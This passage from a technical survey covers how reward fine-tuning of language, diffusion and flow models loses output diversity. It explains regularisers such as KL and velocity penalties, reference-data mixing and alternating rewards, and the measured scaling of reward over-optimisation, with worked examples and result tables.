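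Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the entropy bonus only where the reference probability is above a threshold, and keep a KL penalty elsewhere. For Llama-2-7B at β = 1 and a threshold of 0.3, the divergence between the model's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57. Even with this closer match, entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, while the average response grew from 108 to 254 tokens.

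Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian reading of the penalty suggests that if the reference model is a prior containing information missing from the reward, it should influence the answer. This argument is more convincing for facts and fluency than for a choice of drink.

Matching the division of opinion may also not be the right goal. Always suggesting tea gives 60% of people what they prefer, while suggesting it at random 60% of the time satisfies only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%. Matching makes more sense when the answers are meant to represent a population, as in a simulated survey. For one person who wants a drink, it would be better to ask which they like.

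## Velocity penalties, reference data and multiple rewards

A KL penalty is practical only if the training code can quickly compute how probable an output is under both the fine-tuned model and the reference. This takes one pass through each network for language models, but it takes so much computation for flow models that researchers have looked for other ways to preserve variety. They penalise changes in velocity, mix reference data into every round, or alternate between several rewards.

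### Why KL is costly for flow models

If a flow model follows the velocity v(x_t, t) from noise x₀ at t = 0 to an image x₁ at t = 1, the log density of the image is

ln p(x₁) = ln p₀(x₀) − ∫ div v(x_t, t) dt,

where p₀ is the density of the noise. The divergence, div v, is the sum of the derivatives of each component of v with respect to its own coordinate, and it measures how fast the flow spreads probability out. To evaluate this formula for a given image, the code must run the flow backwards to find the noise it came from and compute the divergence at every step. For an image represented by 16,384 numbers, the exact divergence is a sum of 16,384 derivatives.

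Fan and colleagues describe the usual shortcut, which multiplies the matrix of derivatives by a random vector on both sides. The result is correct on average and needs only one derivative calculation per vector, but it is noisy. The KL divergence also requires the reference model's density for the same image. Because the image follows a different path back under the reference model, the code must repeat the whole calculation.

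Regularising toward a reference model is easier for diffusion models that add fresh noise at every step. Each denoising step samples from a normal distribution whose mean comes from the network. If the fine-tuned and reference models use the same variance σ², the KL divergence for one step is |μ − μ_ref|²/(2σ²), where μ and μ_ref are their means. Adding up the steps gives the divergence between entire denoising paths. DPOK (2023), an early method for fine-tuning diffusion models with reinforcement learning, used this approach. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* that the path divergence is an upper bound on the divergence between the distributions of finished images.

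The bound can be loose because two models may produce the same images by different paths. It also becomes useless as σ shrinks. A flow model that adds no noise has σ = 0, so any difference in the means makes the path divergence infinite.

### A penalty on velocities

Fan and colleagues therefore penalise the difference in velocity directly. In each round they sample images x₁ from the current model, mix them with noise to get points x_t, and minimise the average of

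w(x₁)·|v(x_t, t) − u|² + α·|v(x_t, t) − v_ref(x_t, t)|²,

where u is the velocity that leads from x_t to x₁. The first term is ordinary reward-weighting. The second costs only one extra pass through the reference network, and α sets its strength.

They justify the penalty with a bound on the Wasserstein-2 distance between the models' outputs:

W₂² ≤ e^(2L)·∫ E[|v(x_t, t) − v_ref(x_t, t)|²] dt.

Here L limits how quickly the reference velocity can change between neighbouring points. To prove the bound, we start both models from the same noise and track the gap between their paths. The gap grows because the two models have different velocities at the same point, and also because the paths have reached different points, where even a single velocity field takes different values. The second effect adds at most L times the current gap to the rate of growth, which produces the exponential factor.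 W₂ is the smallest root-mean-square distance over all ways of pairing images from the two distributions, so it cannot exceed the distance we get by pairing images that came from the same noise.

If the velocities differ by at most ε on average, W₂ is at most ε·e^L, which is 2.7ε for L = 1 but about 22,000ε for L = 10. L can be large for image models, since near the end of generation a small change in x_t may decide which image appears. The bound guarantees that equal velocities give equal outputs, but it may be too loose to be informative about the variety a particular α preserves. A collapsed model also has a finite W₂ from the reference, equal to the reference's standard deviation for a point mass at its mean, so a large enough reward could still outweigh the penalty for complete collapse.

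### What the penalised loss learns

Fan and colleagues' Theorem 4 states that each round of penalised training gives

p_n(x) ∝ w(x)·p_(n−1)(x)·exp(−b·D(x)),

where b is proportional to α and D(x) is the average squared gap between the current and reference velocities on noisy versions of x. This looks like reward-weighting with a penalty subtracted from the reward, but it doesn't follow from the loss.

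The loss is a sum of squares, so its exact minimiser is easy to find. Fix a noisy point x and set the derivative with respect to v(x) to zero. The result is

v(x) = (E[w·u | x] + α·v_ref(x)) / (E[w | x] + α),

where the averages run over the images that could have produced x. This is a blend of two velocities: the one that unpenalised reward-weighting would learn, and the reference's. The reference has a share of α/(E[w | x] + α).

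In the first round, the blend is inconsistent with Theorem 4. The current model is still the reference, so D is zero everywhere and, under the theorem, α should have no effect. But v_ref(x) is then the plain average E[u | x], so the blend becomes E[(w + α)·u | x] / E[w + α | x], which is exactly the result of reward-weighting with weights w + α instead of w. In the four-output example with w = exp(r) and α = 1, the probability of output D rises from 10% to 27%, rather than the 31% that the theorem implies. Training on a mixture of 80% reward-weighted data and 20% reference data would give the same distribution.

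In later rounds, the blend need not correspond to any reweighting. In an extreme case on a line, the current model always produces 10 and the reference always produces 0. If w(10) = α, the new model trained on the blended velocity always produces 5, halfway between them. Under Theorem 4, the model would still always produce 10, because multiplying probabilities cannot create an output that the current model never produces.

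The proof has a gap because it assumes that training makes an output's probability proportional to exp(−γ × its loss), which training on a regression loss does not generally do. Applied consistently at α = 0, the assumption would imply that highly weighted outputs become less likely, since their weights multiply their loss. Fan and colleagues avoid this result by treating the fitting error as negligible and restoring the factor w(x) separately.

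Even if Theorem 4 were correct, it would not by itself rule out collapse. If D settles to fixed values, the formula amounts to repeated reward-weighting with an adjusted reward, and the model converges to whichever output has the highest adjusted reward. Variety would survive only if the penalty happened to make several outputs tie for the highest adjusted reward. The practical case for the velocity penalty therefore depends on experiments.

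### Tests on digits, small images and Stable Diffusion 3

Fan and colleagues rewarded a model for drawing even handwritten digits and raised α from 0 to 0.8 while keeping τ = 10. Samples became visibly more varied, and the reward stayed close to its maximum of 1. Rewarding odd digits instead gave similar results.

The exact minimiser doesn't easily explain this improvement. At τ = 10, a clearly even digit has a weight of about e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000, so with α = 0.8 the reference would contribute only 0.004% of the velocity wherever such digits are likely. The reference would dominate only at points that lead to odd digits. Either the code rescales the weights, or the penalty helps by stabilising an imperfect training process.

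More generally, the strength of the penalty depends on the scale of the weights. Adding a constant to every reward has no effect in ideal reward-weighting, but here it multiplies w, which weakens the penalty. A value of α that works for one reward may be far too small for another.

For small colour images from a model trained on CIFAR-10, the reward favoured images that compress to small files. As α rose from 0 to 1, the final reward fell and the model stayed closer to the reference. The distance to the reference is an estimate from the upper bound on W₂, which is essentially the penalty itself, so it was bound to fall as the penalty increased and is not a separate measure of variety.

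The tests on Stable Diffusion 3 do measure variety separately, as the average distance between CLIP features. Fan and colleagues compared methods on the prompt "a cat in the sky", with 64 images per score. They also added their penalty to RAFT and to ReFT, another method that trains on the model's own samples:

| Method | CLIP score, no penalty | CLIP score, penalty | Diversity, no penalty | Diversity, penalty |
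|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-weighting | 33.63 | 35.46 | 3.47 | 4.21 |
| RAFT | 29.30 | 30.88 | 2.05 | 2.81 |
| ReFT | 29.32 | 32.03 | 3.26 | 3.63 |

The pretrained model had a CLIP score of 28.69 and a diversity of 4.78. The penalty recovered 56% of the diversity that reward-weighting had lost, and about a quarter of what the other two methods had lost.

The penalty also raised the reward in all three cases. A penalty can only lower expected reward at the true optimum, so the unpenalised runs must have stopped short of the best reward available. As with DRIFT, protecting variety seems to have helped the search. With τ = 0.1 and α = 1, the reference's share of the velocity is about 5% at the start and 3% at the final score. That is small, but the reward's pull is of comparable size, since one extra CLIP point changes relative probabilities by only about 10% per round. The evidence is encouraging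 but comes from a single prompt.

### Adjusting the penalty for each sample

ADRPO (2025), a later method from the same group, gives images with above-average rewards a weaker penalty and those with below-average rewards a stronger one. This is meant to let the model move freely toward good images while staying close to the reference elsewhere.

If α depends on the finished image, the blend formula still holds with α replaced by E[α | x], its average over the images that could have produced the noisy point x. Early in generation, x is almost pure noise and could lead to nearly any image, so this average is close to the overall mean and making α depend on the image has little effect. The dependence matters mostly in later steps, once the content of the image is largely settled. Sample-dependent penalties should therefore influence details more than composition, at least when the network fits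 the loss well.

### Rewarding the shape of the output distribution

A more basic limitation of velocity penalties is that they penalise changes in how a model generates images, even if the images stay the same. Passaro and colleagues keep a velocity penalty for stability but add a second term that measures the generated distribution p directly. Their objective subtracts γ·R(p) from the expected reward, where R measures how far the outputs have moved from the reference or how similar they are to one another.

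R depends on the whole distribution, but training needs a score for each image. They obtain it by asking how much R would change if slightly more probability went to image x. The negative of this rate of change is a bonus b(x; p), and the optimum under a KL penalty becomes

p(x) ∝ q(x)·exp((r(x) + γ·b(x; p))/β).

This is the usual tilt with an adjusted reward, except that p appears on both sides of the equation. Training approaches the solution gradually by recomputing the bonus from each new batch.

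The main version uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two sets of samples. An image's bonus is its average distance from other generated images minus its average distance from images produced by the reference model.

In the simplest case, where any two different outputs count as equally far apart, the bonus reduces to q(x) − p(x), which penalises outputs in proportion to the probability they have gained. Unlike a KL penalty, this changes the relative probabilities of outputs with equal rewards. Suppose two correct answers have reference probabilities of 40% and 10%, and training has removed all wrong answers. The ordinary tilt gives them 80% and 20%. With γ = 2β, the bonus lowers the more common one to 74%.

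One of the other two versions uses the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of image features. The other uses DreamSim similarity and gives the same bonus as DRIFT.

Passaro and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, which checks whether an image contains the right objects in the right arrangement, and on a task that requires legible text. Their baseline was RAM, a recent reward-weighted method with a velocity penalty, for which they tried several penalty strengths. To keep the comparison fair, they used the first checkpoint in each run that reached a given reward and averaged over three seeds. Drift is the Fréchet distance from the pretrained model's images:

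| Method | GenEval 0.96: drift | GenEval 0.96: diversity | Text 0.96: drift | Text 0.96: diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | – | 0.302 | – | 0.258 |
| RAM, velocity penalty only | 119.9 | 0.174 | 136.8 | 0.192 |
| With MMD bonus | 110.8 | 0.196 | 124.9 | 0.197 |
| With Fréchet bonus | 112.0 | 0.193 | 121.5 | 0.213 |
| With DreamSim bonus | 114.5 | 0.225 | 136.1 | 0.224 |

On GenEval, only one of RAM's four penalty strengths reached 0.96 on all three seeds, and stronger penalties stopped RAM earlier. Tuning the velocity penalty alone could not reproduce the bonuses' results. The DreamSim bonus raised diversity by 29%, but the diversity measure here uses a variant of DreamSim. The MMD version is a cleaner test because it uses no outside feature extractor. It raised diversity by 13% on GenEval and 3% on text, with less drift on both.

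These are useful gains for 3–9% more time per training step. But the most varied fine-tuned model on GenEval was still a quarter less diverse than the pretrained model.

### Mixing in reference data

A simpler way to stay close to the reference is to keep training on its samples. Ferbach and colleagues analyse a loop in which each round combines reference data with the outputs that people picked from pools of K:

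p_(n+1)(x) = q(x)/(1 + λ) + (λ/(1 + λ))·p_n(x)·M(x).

M(x) is the multiplier from choosing among K outputs, and λ is the ratio of picked data to reference data. With λ = 1, half the training data come from the reference. The reference can be the original model or a collection of real images.

The second term is never negative, so after every round p(x) ≥ q(x)/(1 + λ). Every output keeps at least 1/(1 + λ) of its original probability, whatever the reward and however long training lasts. The forward KL, KL(q, p), therefore never exceeds ln(1 + λ), which is 0.69 nats for λ = 1. This guarantee is simpler than any that the ordinary KL penalty gives, whatever its setting.

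The guarantee also applies to bad outputs. If the reference answers 10% of questions correctly, a model trained with λ = 1 will be wrong at least 45% of the time. The mean reward cannot exceed (E_q[r] + λ·r*)/(1 + λ), where r* is the highest possible reward. In the four-output example, this limit is 1.73 for λ = 1 and 2.35 for λ = 9, where only a tenth of the data come from the reference.

Ferbach and colleagues also bound the reverse KL:

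KL(p_n, q) ≤ −ln(1 − λ(K − 1)), provided λ < 1/(K − 1).

The bound holds because M(x) cannot exceed K. If every output has at most m times its reference probability in one round, then every output has at most (1 + λKm)/(1 + λ) times its reference probability in the next. Repeating this step gives a limit of 1/(1 − λ(K − 1)). The condition requires more than 75% reference data with pools of four, and it quickly becomes impractical with larger pools.

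Their lower bound on the reward is cautious as well. It guarantees that the mean of exp(r) exceeds its initial value by at least

(λ/(1 + λ)³)·((K − 1)/K)·Var_q(exp(r))/exp(r*).

This guarantee shows that the reward improves but is a poor guide to how much. For the four-output example with λ = 1 and very large pools, the guaranteed rise in the mean is from 3.91 to 4.05, but the mean reaches about 7.0. The guaranteed gain is largest at λ = 0.5 and shrinks toward zero as λ grows, even though more selection should increase the reward.

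For large pools the end point has a closed form. Replace M(x) with exp(r(x))/c, where c is the mean of exp(r) under p, and set p_(n+1) equal to p_n. Solving for p(x) gives

p(x) = (c/λ)·q(x) / ((1 + λ)c/λ − exp(r(x))).

This is the optimum under a forward-KL penalty with coefficient c/λ, but with exp(r) in place of the reward. Outputs with equal rewards again keep their reference proportions. The table compares it with tilts in the four-output example:

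| Distribution | A | B | C | D | Mean reward | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.95 | 1.28 |
| Reference data, λ = 1 | 0.215 | 0.186 | 0.212 | 0.387 | 1.58 | 1.34 |
| Tilt, s = 0.76 | 0.152 | 0.244 | 0.348 | 0.255 | 1.58 | 1.35 |
| Tilt, s = 2 | 0.014 | 0.078 | 0.385 | 0.523 | 2.16 | 0.97 |

Mixing in reference data preserves far more entropy than the tilt with s = 2, but mostly because the mean reward is lower. A weaker tilt with the same mean reward as mixing has almost the same entropy and is closer to the reference in reverse KL (0.23 nats against 0.31). Compared with this weaker tilt, mixing puts more probability on the worst and best outputs and less on C, which is both good and fairly common.

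In Ferbach and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10, two-thirds of the data in each round were real images and one-third were generated images selected for the classifier's confidence. The classes stayed roughly balanced, although the theoretical guarantee would have allowed a class that started with 10% of the images to fall to 6.7% or rise to 40%. The average reward rose before levelling off.

### When people disagree

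Ferbach and colleagues assume everyone shares one reward. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) adds a random term ε to each candidate's score to represent differences in taste and inconsistent choices. When the pool of candidates is large, the outcome is the same as with a shared reward, except that exp(r(x)) is replaced by Q(x), the average of exp(r(x) + ε).

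Averaging exponentials favours divisive outputs. If everyone gives one picture a score of 1, its Q is 2.7. If half the people give a second picture 2.5 and the other half give it −0.5, its average score is also 1, but its Q is 6.4. Without reference data, the second picture eventually displaces the first.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that, for pools of K, the loop converges to a unique distribution from any starting point if more than (K − 1)/K of the data come from the reference. Ferbach and colleagues' KL bound has the same threshold. With K = 4 and 80% reference data, the distance to the limit shrinks by at least a fifth per round. Below the threshold, convergence for finite pools remains an open question.

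They also prove that small errors in the reward then cause only small changes in the result. A loop without reference data lacks this stability, because a tiny error can change which of two nearly tied outputs ranks best.

For very large pools, convergence requires the fraction of reference data to exceed 1/I, where I is the average of Q*/(Q* − Q(x)) under the reference and Q* is the highest value of Q. If the best outputs have positive probability under the reference, as they always do when there are finitely many outputs, I is infinite and any amount of reference data is enough. For continuous outputs with one smooth peak in three or more dimensions, I is finite, so the fraction of reference data can be too small for convergence.

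Zhao and colleagues do not analyse that case, but the same equation appears in a 1978 model of mutation and selection by the mathematician J. F. C. Kingman. In Kingman's model, any probability that the closed-form solution cannot account for concentrates on the single fittest type. Suppose that, for x drawn from the reference, y = Q(x)/Q* has density 2(1 − y) between 0 and 1, so that outputs become rarer as they approach the best. Then I = 2. With 25% reference data, the closed form accounts for only half the probability, and the other half collapses onto the best output. Reference data always keep the original outputs in the distribution, but they don't always stop the rest of it from collapsing onto a single output.

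### When preferences drift

People's tastes may also change in response to what models produce. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) represent each output as a list of features and users' tastes as a direction in the space of those features. An output's reward is high if its features point in that direction. After each round, tastes move part of the way toward the average features of the new model's outputs.

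Without reference data, any output with distinct features can become a stable end point, where the model produces only that output and users have come to prefer it. An output's initial advantage then matters more than its quality. Wei and colleagues call this winner lock-in, but their theorem covers only models that are already close to collapse. Its conditions imply that the winning output starts with at least 75% of the probability and that users' tastes already align almost exactly with it. The theorem does not determine which output wins when the model starts with varied outputs.

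With enough reference data, the model and users' tastes together converge to a single state, whatever the starting point. The proof requires each round to bring any two possible states closer together, and its estimates are very conservative. When the parameter for how sharply users choose is 1, the proof's general bound on how strongly selection responds to the model is about 139. With that bound, the proof applies only if data picked by users make up less than 0.7% of each round, even when tastes are fixed.

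The simpler guarantee needs no such condition. If half the data come from the reference, every output keeps at least half its original probability, however tastes change. Preventing total collapse is therefore much easier than ensuring that the outcome doesn't depend on the starting point. Wei and colleagues also propose an algorithm for choosing the reference data and their share to preserve a required level of diversity at the lowest cost.

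### Alternating between rewards

Falahati and colleagues show that disagreement can prevent collapse without any reference data. In their model, each selection uses one of two rewards, chosen at random, for the entire pool. If the first reward applies with probability m and pools are large, one round gives

p_(n+1)(x) = p_n(x)·[m·exp(r₁(x))/Z₁ + (1 − m)·exp(r₂(x))/Z₂],

where Z₁ and Z₂ are the averages of exp(r₁) and exp(r₂) under the current model.

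Using a separate average for each reward protects the less common output. Suppose exp(r₁) is 10 for output X and 1 for output Y, exp(r₂) is 1 for X and 10 for Y, and m = 0.5. If X has 90% of the probability, Z₁ is 9.1 but Z₂ is only 1.9. Y therefore gains a lot when the second reward applies, because most of the pool scores poorly on it. X's share falls to 73% after one round and 59% after two, and it approaches 50%.

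Averaging the two scores into one reward would not have this effect. X and Y would tie, so the 90:10 split would remain. If their averages differed even slightly, the higher-scoring one would eventually take over.

This also explains why Zhao and colleagues reach a different conclusion about disagreement. In their model, each candidate gets its own random variation in taste, as if a different person scored each one, and the variations average out into a single Q. In Falahati and colleagues' model, one preference applies to the whole pool of candidates, so a minority can choose its favourite whenever its turn comes, as long as the pool contains it.

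### The separation assumptions

The proof uses two regions, each containing the outputs that score within ε of the maximum on one of the rewards. The regions must not overlap, and both must have positive probability at the start. The proof relies mainly on two further assumptions.

One is that outputs in either region score poorly on the other reward. If they score at least Δ − ε below that reward's maximum, the leakage factor κ = exp(−(Δ − 2ε)) limits how much that reward can reinforce the wrong region. Falahati and colleagues prove that neither region can disappear if m lies between κ₁ and 1 − κ₂, where κ₁ and κ₂ are the leakage factors for the first and second rewards. The first region's eventual share is then between (m − κ₁)/(1 − κ₁) and m/(1 − κ₂). In the X and Y example, where both factors are 0.1, a mixture with m = 0.7 must give X a share between 67% and 78%, and solving for the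 end point gives 74%. The first region's share approaches m as both leakage factors approach zero.

The other assumption is that every output outside the two regions loses probability by at least a fixed factor in every round. This rules out successful compromises. We can add a compromise output to the example, with exp(r₁) and exp(r₂) both equal to 6. When X and Y are at 50% each, Z₁ and Z₂ are both 5.5, so the compromise's probability grows by 9% per round. Once it dominates, X and Y both have multipliers of 0.92 and cannot return. The model collapses onto an output that scores acceptably on both rewards but highest on neither. The assumption also depends on Z₁ and Z₂ throughout training, so developers cannot verify it by inspecting the rewards alone.

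This kind of collapse occurs in Falahati and colleagues' own simulations, which varied the distance between the best points for two rewards on a plane. The model kept two clusters when the points were far apart, but collapsed to a region between them when the distance fell below about 2.

They interpret the mixture as a fair bargain because it maximises a weighted Nash product, which multiplies each side's gain over having no agreement. If the first region's share is a, the first side's gain is proportional to a and the second side's to 1 − a, so the weighted product is a^m·(1 − a)^(1−m), which is largest at a = m. The mathematics is correct, but the argument covers only mixtures of the two regions. A compromise output might suit both sides better than a mixture that satisfies each only part of the time.

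### Variety within each region

Even when two regions both remain probable, variety within each can be lost. In the earlier example, suppose a third output X′ resembles X but has exp(r₁) = 9 instead of 10. With X and Y near 50% each, X's multiplier is 1.00 and that of X′ is 0.91. After 50 rounds, the ratio of X's probability to that of X′ has grown more than a hundredfold. Alternating rewards can therefore end with one output per reward, which for two equally frequent rewards means an entropy of only ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats.

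Falahati and colleagues' theorem on diversity does not rule this out. They prove that the variance of each reward stays positive, which is true even of a model with only two outputs. They also prove that if both rewards are constant within a region, the original distribution within that region survives. This is the earlier result for ties, applied to each region separately.

Their experiments on CIFAR-10 used a classifier's probability for a different class of object as each reward. They measured the entropy of the class proportions, which would be 2.30 for ten equally common classes, and the variance of images within classes:

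| Rewards, equally frequent | Class entropy | Effective number of classes | Variance within classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 3.0 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 1.36 | 3.9 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 1.67 | 5.3 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 1.69 | 5.4 | 0.85 |

Adding a second reward greatly increased variety both between and within classes. Variance within classes may be high because these rewards are nearly flat near their maximum, as a good classifier gives many clear pictures of an airplane almost the same probability. A reward that ranks pictures more finely, such as an aesthetic score, could narrow each class much further. With two rewards, the model kept an effective number of three classes, so it had not yet reached the theoretical limit, in which classes that no reward favours disappear.

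Class entropy collapsed at less unequal reward frequencies than the large-pool theory suggests. It was 0.79 when one of two rewards applied 40% of the time, but only 0.04 at 30%. With little leakage, a stable 30:70 split would have an entropy of 0.61. Small pools could explain the drop, because a rare output's multiplier cannot exceed the pool size K when its reward applies. If that reward applies a fraction m of the time, the multiplier averages at most about m·K over many selections. With pools of three, this limit is 1.2 at m = 0.4 but 0.9 at m = 0.3, which is below 1, so the rarer class would die out. A minority preference therefore needs large enough pools, as well as regular use of its reward, to persist.

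## Measurements of reward over-optimisation

In the four-output example, output D has the highest proxy reward and takes over as training continues. Suppose that this score is a mistake. D's gold reward is 0, while A, B and C have gold rewards equal to their proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Reward-weighting with τ = 1 then gives:

| Rounds | KL from q (nats) | Mean proxy reward | Mean gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
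| 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 1.74 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 2.16 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.79 | 2.43 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 2.22 | 2.49 | 0.03 |

The first round helps because A loses most of its probability and C gains nearly as much as D does. Later rounds mostly raise D's probability, and by the fifth round the model is worse than it was before the first.

The turning point follows from the covariance rule for tilts. As the strength s increases, the mean gold reward changes at a rate equal to Cov(proxy, gold) under the current model. This covariance starts at 0.435 and reaches zero near s = 1.1, where the mean gold reward peaks at 0.97 with a KL divergence of 0.44 nats. The best KL coefficient in this example is therefore about 0.9. The proxy reward keeps rising smoothly past this point, so finding the peak in gold reward requires a second judge.

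### Human judges and a gold model

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) ran an early experiment that used human judgements to measure over-optimisation. They trained a reward model on human comparisons of summaries, optimised language models against it with different KL coefficients, and asked people to compare the models' summaries with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but stronger optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

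One of the reward model's errors was a bias toward longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the edited version higher 63% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76% of the time. Training on such a reward model can raise the reward by making summaries longer.

Tracing many such curves in detail with human comparisons is too expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of responses by marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using either PPO without a KL penalty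 or best-of-n, which selects the response with the highest proxy reward from n samples.

Let R be the gain in mean gold reward and d = √KL(p, q). The curves fit two simple formulas:

- Best-of-n: R = d·(α − γ·d)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d·(α − γ·ln d)

The constants α and γ depend on the proxy and the method. For best-of-n, gold reward peaks at d = α/(2γ) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(α/γ − 1) and returns to its starting level at 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot hold for very small d, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

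The best-of-n formula in "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" was chosen using data up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted the gold reward well when tested up to n = 60,000. This is much better evidence for the formula than a close fit to the data used to choose it.

Random noise in the proxy would not by itself make gold reward peak and then fall. If the proxy is the sum of the gold reward and independent noise, both normally distributed, gold reward rises by a fixed share of each gain in proxy reward, so it rises more slowly but never falls. The share is one half if the noise and the gold reward have equal variance. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

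Larger proxies had a smaller γ, so gold reward peaked later and higher. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Repeating the same comparisons did not work as well as collecting new ones. One pass over 8,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.655, while four passes over 2,000 gave 0.684, close to the 0.693 that guessing gives.

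The size of the language model mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model started with a higher gold reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter model and gained less from optimisation, but their gold rewards peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

### The KL divergence of best-of-n

Gao and colleagues did not have to estimate the divergence for best-of-n, because there is a formula. Rank all outputs by proxy reward on a scale from 0 to 1, so that a random output from the reference has a rank u spread evenly over that range. The best of n outputs has density n·u^(n−1) relative to the reference, and the average of ln u under this density is −1/n. The KL divergence is the average log density, so

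KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The reverse KL divergence between best-of-n and the reference model is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. The forward KL is much larger, because best-of-n almost never picks low-scoring outputs. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives an upper bound on it of n − 1 − ln n, which is 992 nats for n = 1,000.

The derivation assumes that ranks are continuous, which fails if the same output can appear twice in a sample. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is in general only an upper bound on the divergence. With two equally likely outputs, one better than the other, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2 ≈ 0.69, but the formula gives 1.40 at n = 10 and grows without limit. The formula is accurate if n² times the probability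 of the most likely output is much less than 1, which is usually true for long texts but often not for very short answers.

Gao and colleagues found that PPO needed a far larger KL divergence from the reference than best-of-n did, both to improve the gold reward and to over-optimise. Stiennon and colleagues had seen the same pattern with human judges: at equal proxy reward, people rated the two methods' summaries about equally, but PPO had moved further from the reference. Exponentially tilting the reference by the proxy reward gives the smallest KL divergence of any distribution with the same mean proxy reward. Any divergence beyond that comes from changes that leave the mean proxy reward unaffected, such as random drift.

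A limit of 10 nats could therefore be strict for one algorithm and loose for another. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

### The KL penalty and early stopping

Gao and colleagues also trained with several KL coefficients, using a proxy and a language model, each with 1.2 billion parameters. At a given divergence, runs with a penalty had a higher proxy reward than those without one, but their gold reward was not measurably different. The penalty only determined where on the gold-reward curve a run ended. Gao and colleagues compare this effect to early stopping, which in the ideal case gives the same distribution as a matching penalty.

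The penalty is still useful despite this result, because a strong enough penalty lets a run settle without anyone stopping it. Developers need some measure of gold reward to choose either the stopping point or the coefficient. The experiment did not compare the variety of outputs, which can differ between models with the same divergence and gold reward.

Gao and colleagues warn that the finding may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. Their baseline was also regularised, because PPO limits how far each step moves from a recent version of the model. They did not know why this indirect limit led to less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty. Ackermann and colleagues found that resetting the reference model raised gold reward at similar proxy reward, so how a model reaches a given proxy reward can affect its gold reward in some settings.

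### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on human comparisons. It rearranges the formula for the penalised optimum to express the reward as β·ln(p(x)/q(x)) plus a constant, β·ln Z. The constant cancels when the Bradley–Terry model compares two responses, so DPO can use β·ln(p(x)/q(x)) as the implied reward. Training adjusts p so that preferred responses have a higher implied reward than rejected ones.

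In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β. GPT-4 was the gold judge, comparing each summary with one from the dataset.

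All three methods produced the familiar curve, in which the win rate rose with KL and then fell. Runs with a weak KL constraint often did best after only a quarter of a pass through the data. IPO over-optimised less than the other two methods. The reinforcement-learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in √KL, which is their best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than its rise and fall.

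The 1-billion-parameter model started to over-optimise almost immediately, while the largest model was much less prone to it. Gao and colleagues found that the language model's size had only a small effect, but that a larger proxy reward model helped. These results seem compatible, because under DPO the language model also supplies the implied reward, so a larger language model is also a larger proxy.

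Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to responses missing from the data. Suppose one person prefers response 1 to response 2, another prefers 2 to 1, and nobody has rated response 3. If the reference gives responses 1 and 2 equal probability, the DPO loss is smallest when the trained model also gives them equal probability. Probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% for the three responses achieve this, but so do 0.5%, 0.5% and 99%. The loss therefore doesn't prevent the model from moving nearly all its probability to the unrated response. In a small simulation with a single comparison, all three methods shifted substantial probability to unseen sequences.

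Ordinary training statistics were poor predictors of over-optimisation. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the implied reward's accuracy on comparisons was clearly related to the win rate.

### Why gains follow the square root of KL

Even a perfect reward gives diminishing returns as KL grows. The proof that the tilt is the penalised optimum also shows that the penalised objective can never exceed β·ln Z. Apply this to the gold reward with β = 1/t. If the gold reward under the reference is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then ln Z = tμ + t²σ²/2, and any model p satisfies

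E[gold] − μ ≤ KL(p, q)/t + t·σ²/2.

This holds for every positive t. Choosing t = √(2·KL)/σ gives the tightest bound:

E[gold] − μ ≤ σ·√(2·KL).

A divergence of 2 nats can raise the mean gold reward by at most 2 standard deviations, and 8 nats by at most 4. Doubling the possible gain takes four times the divergence. Best-of-n comes close to this bound if it selects by the gold reward itself. With n = 1,000, the divergence is about 5.9 nats and the bound is 3.44 standard deviations, while the best of 1,000 normal draws averages 3.24 above the mean.

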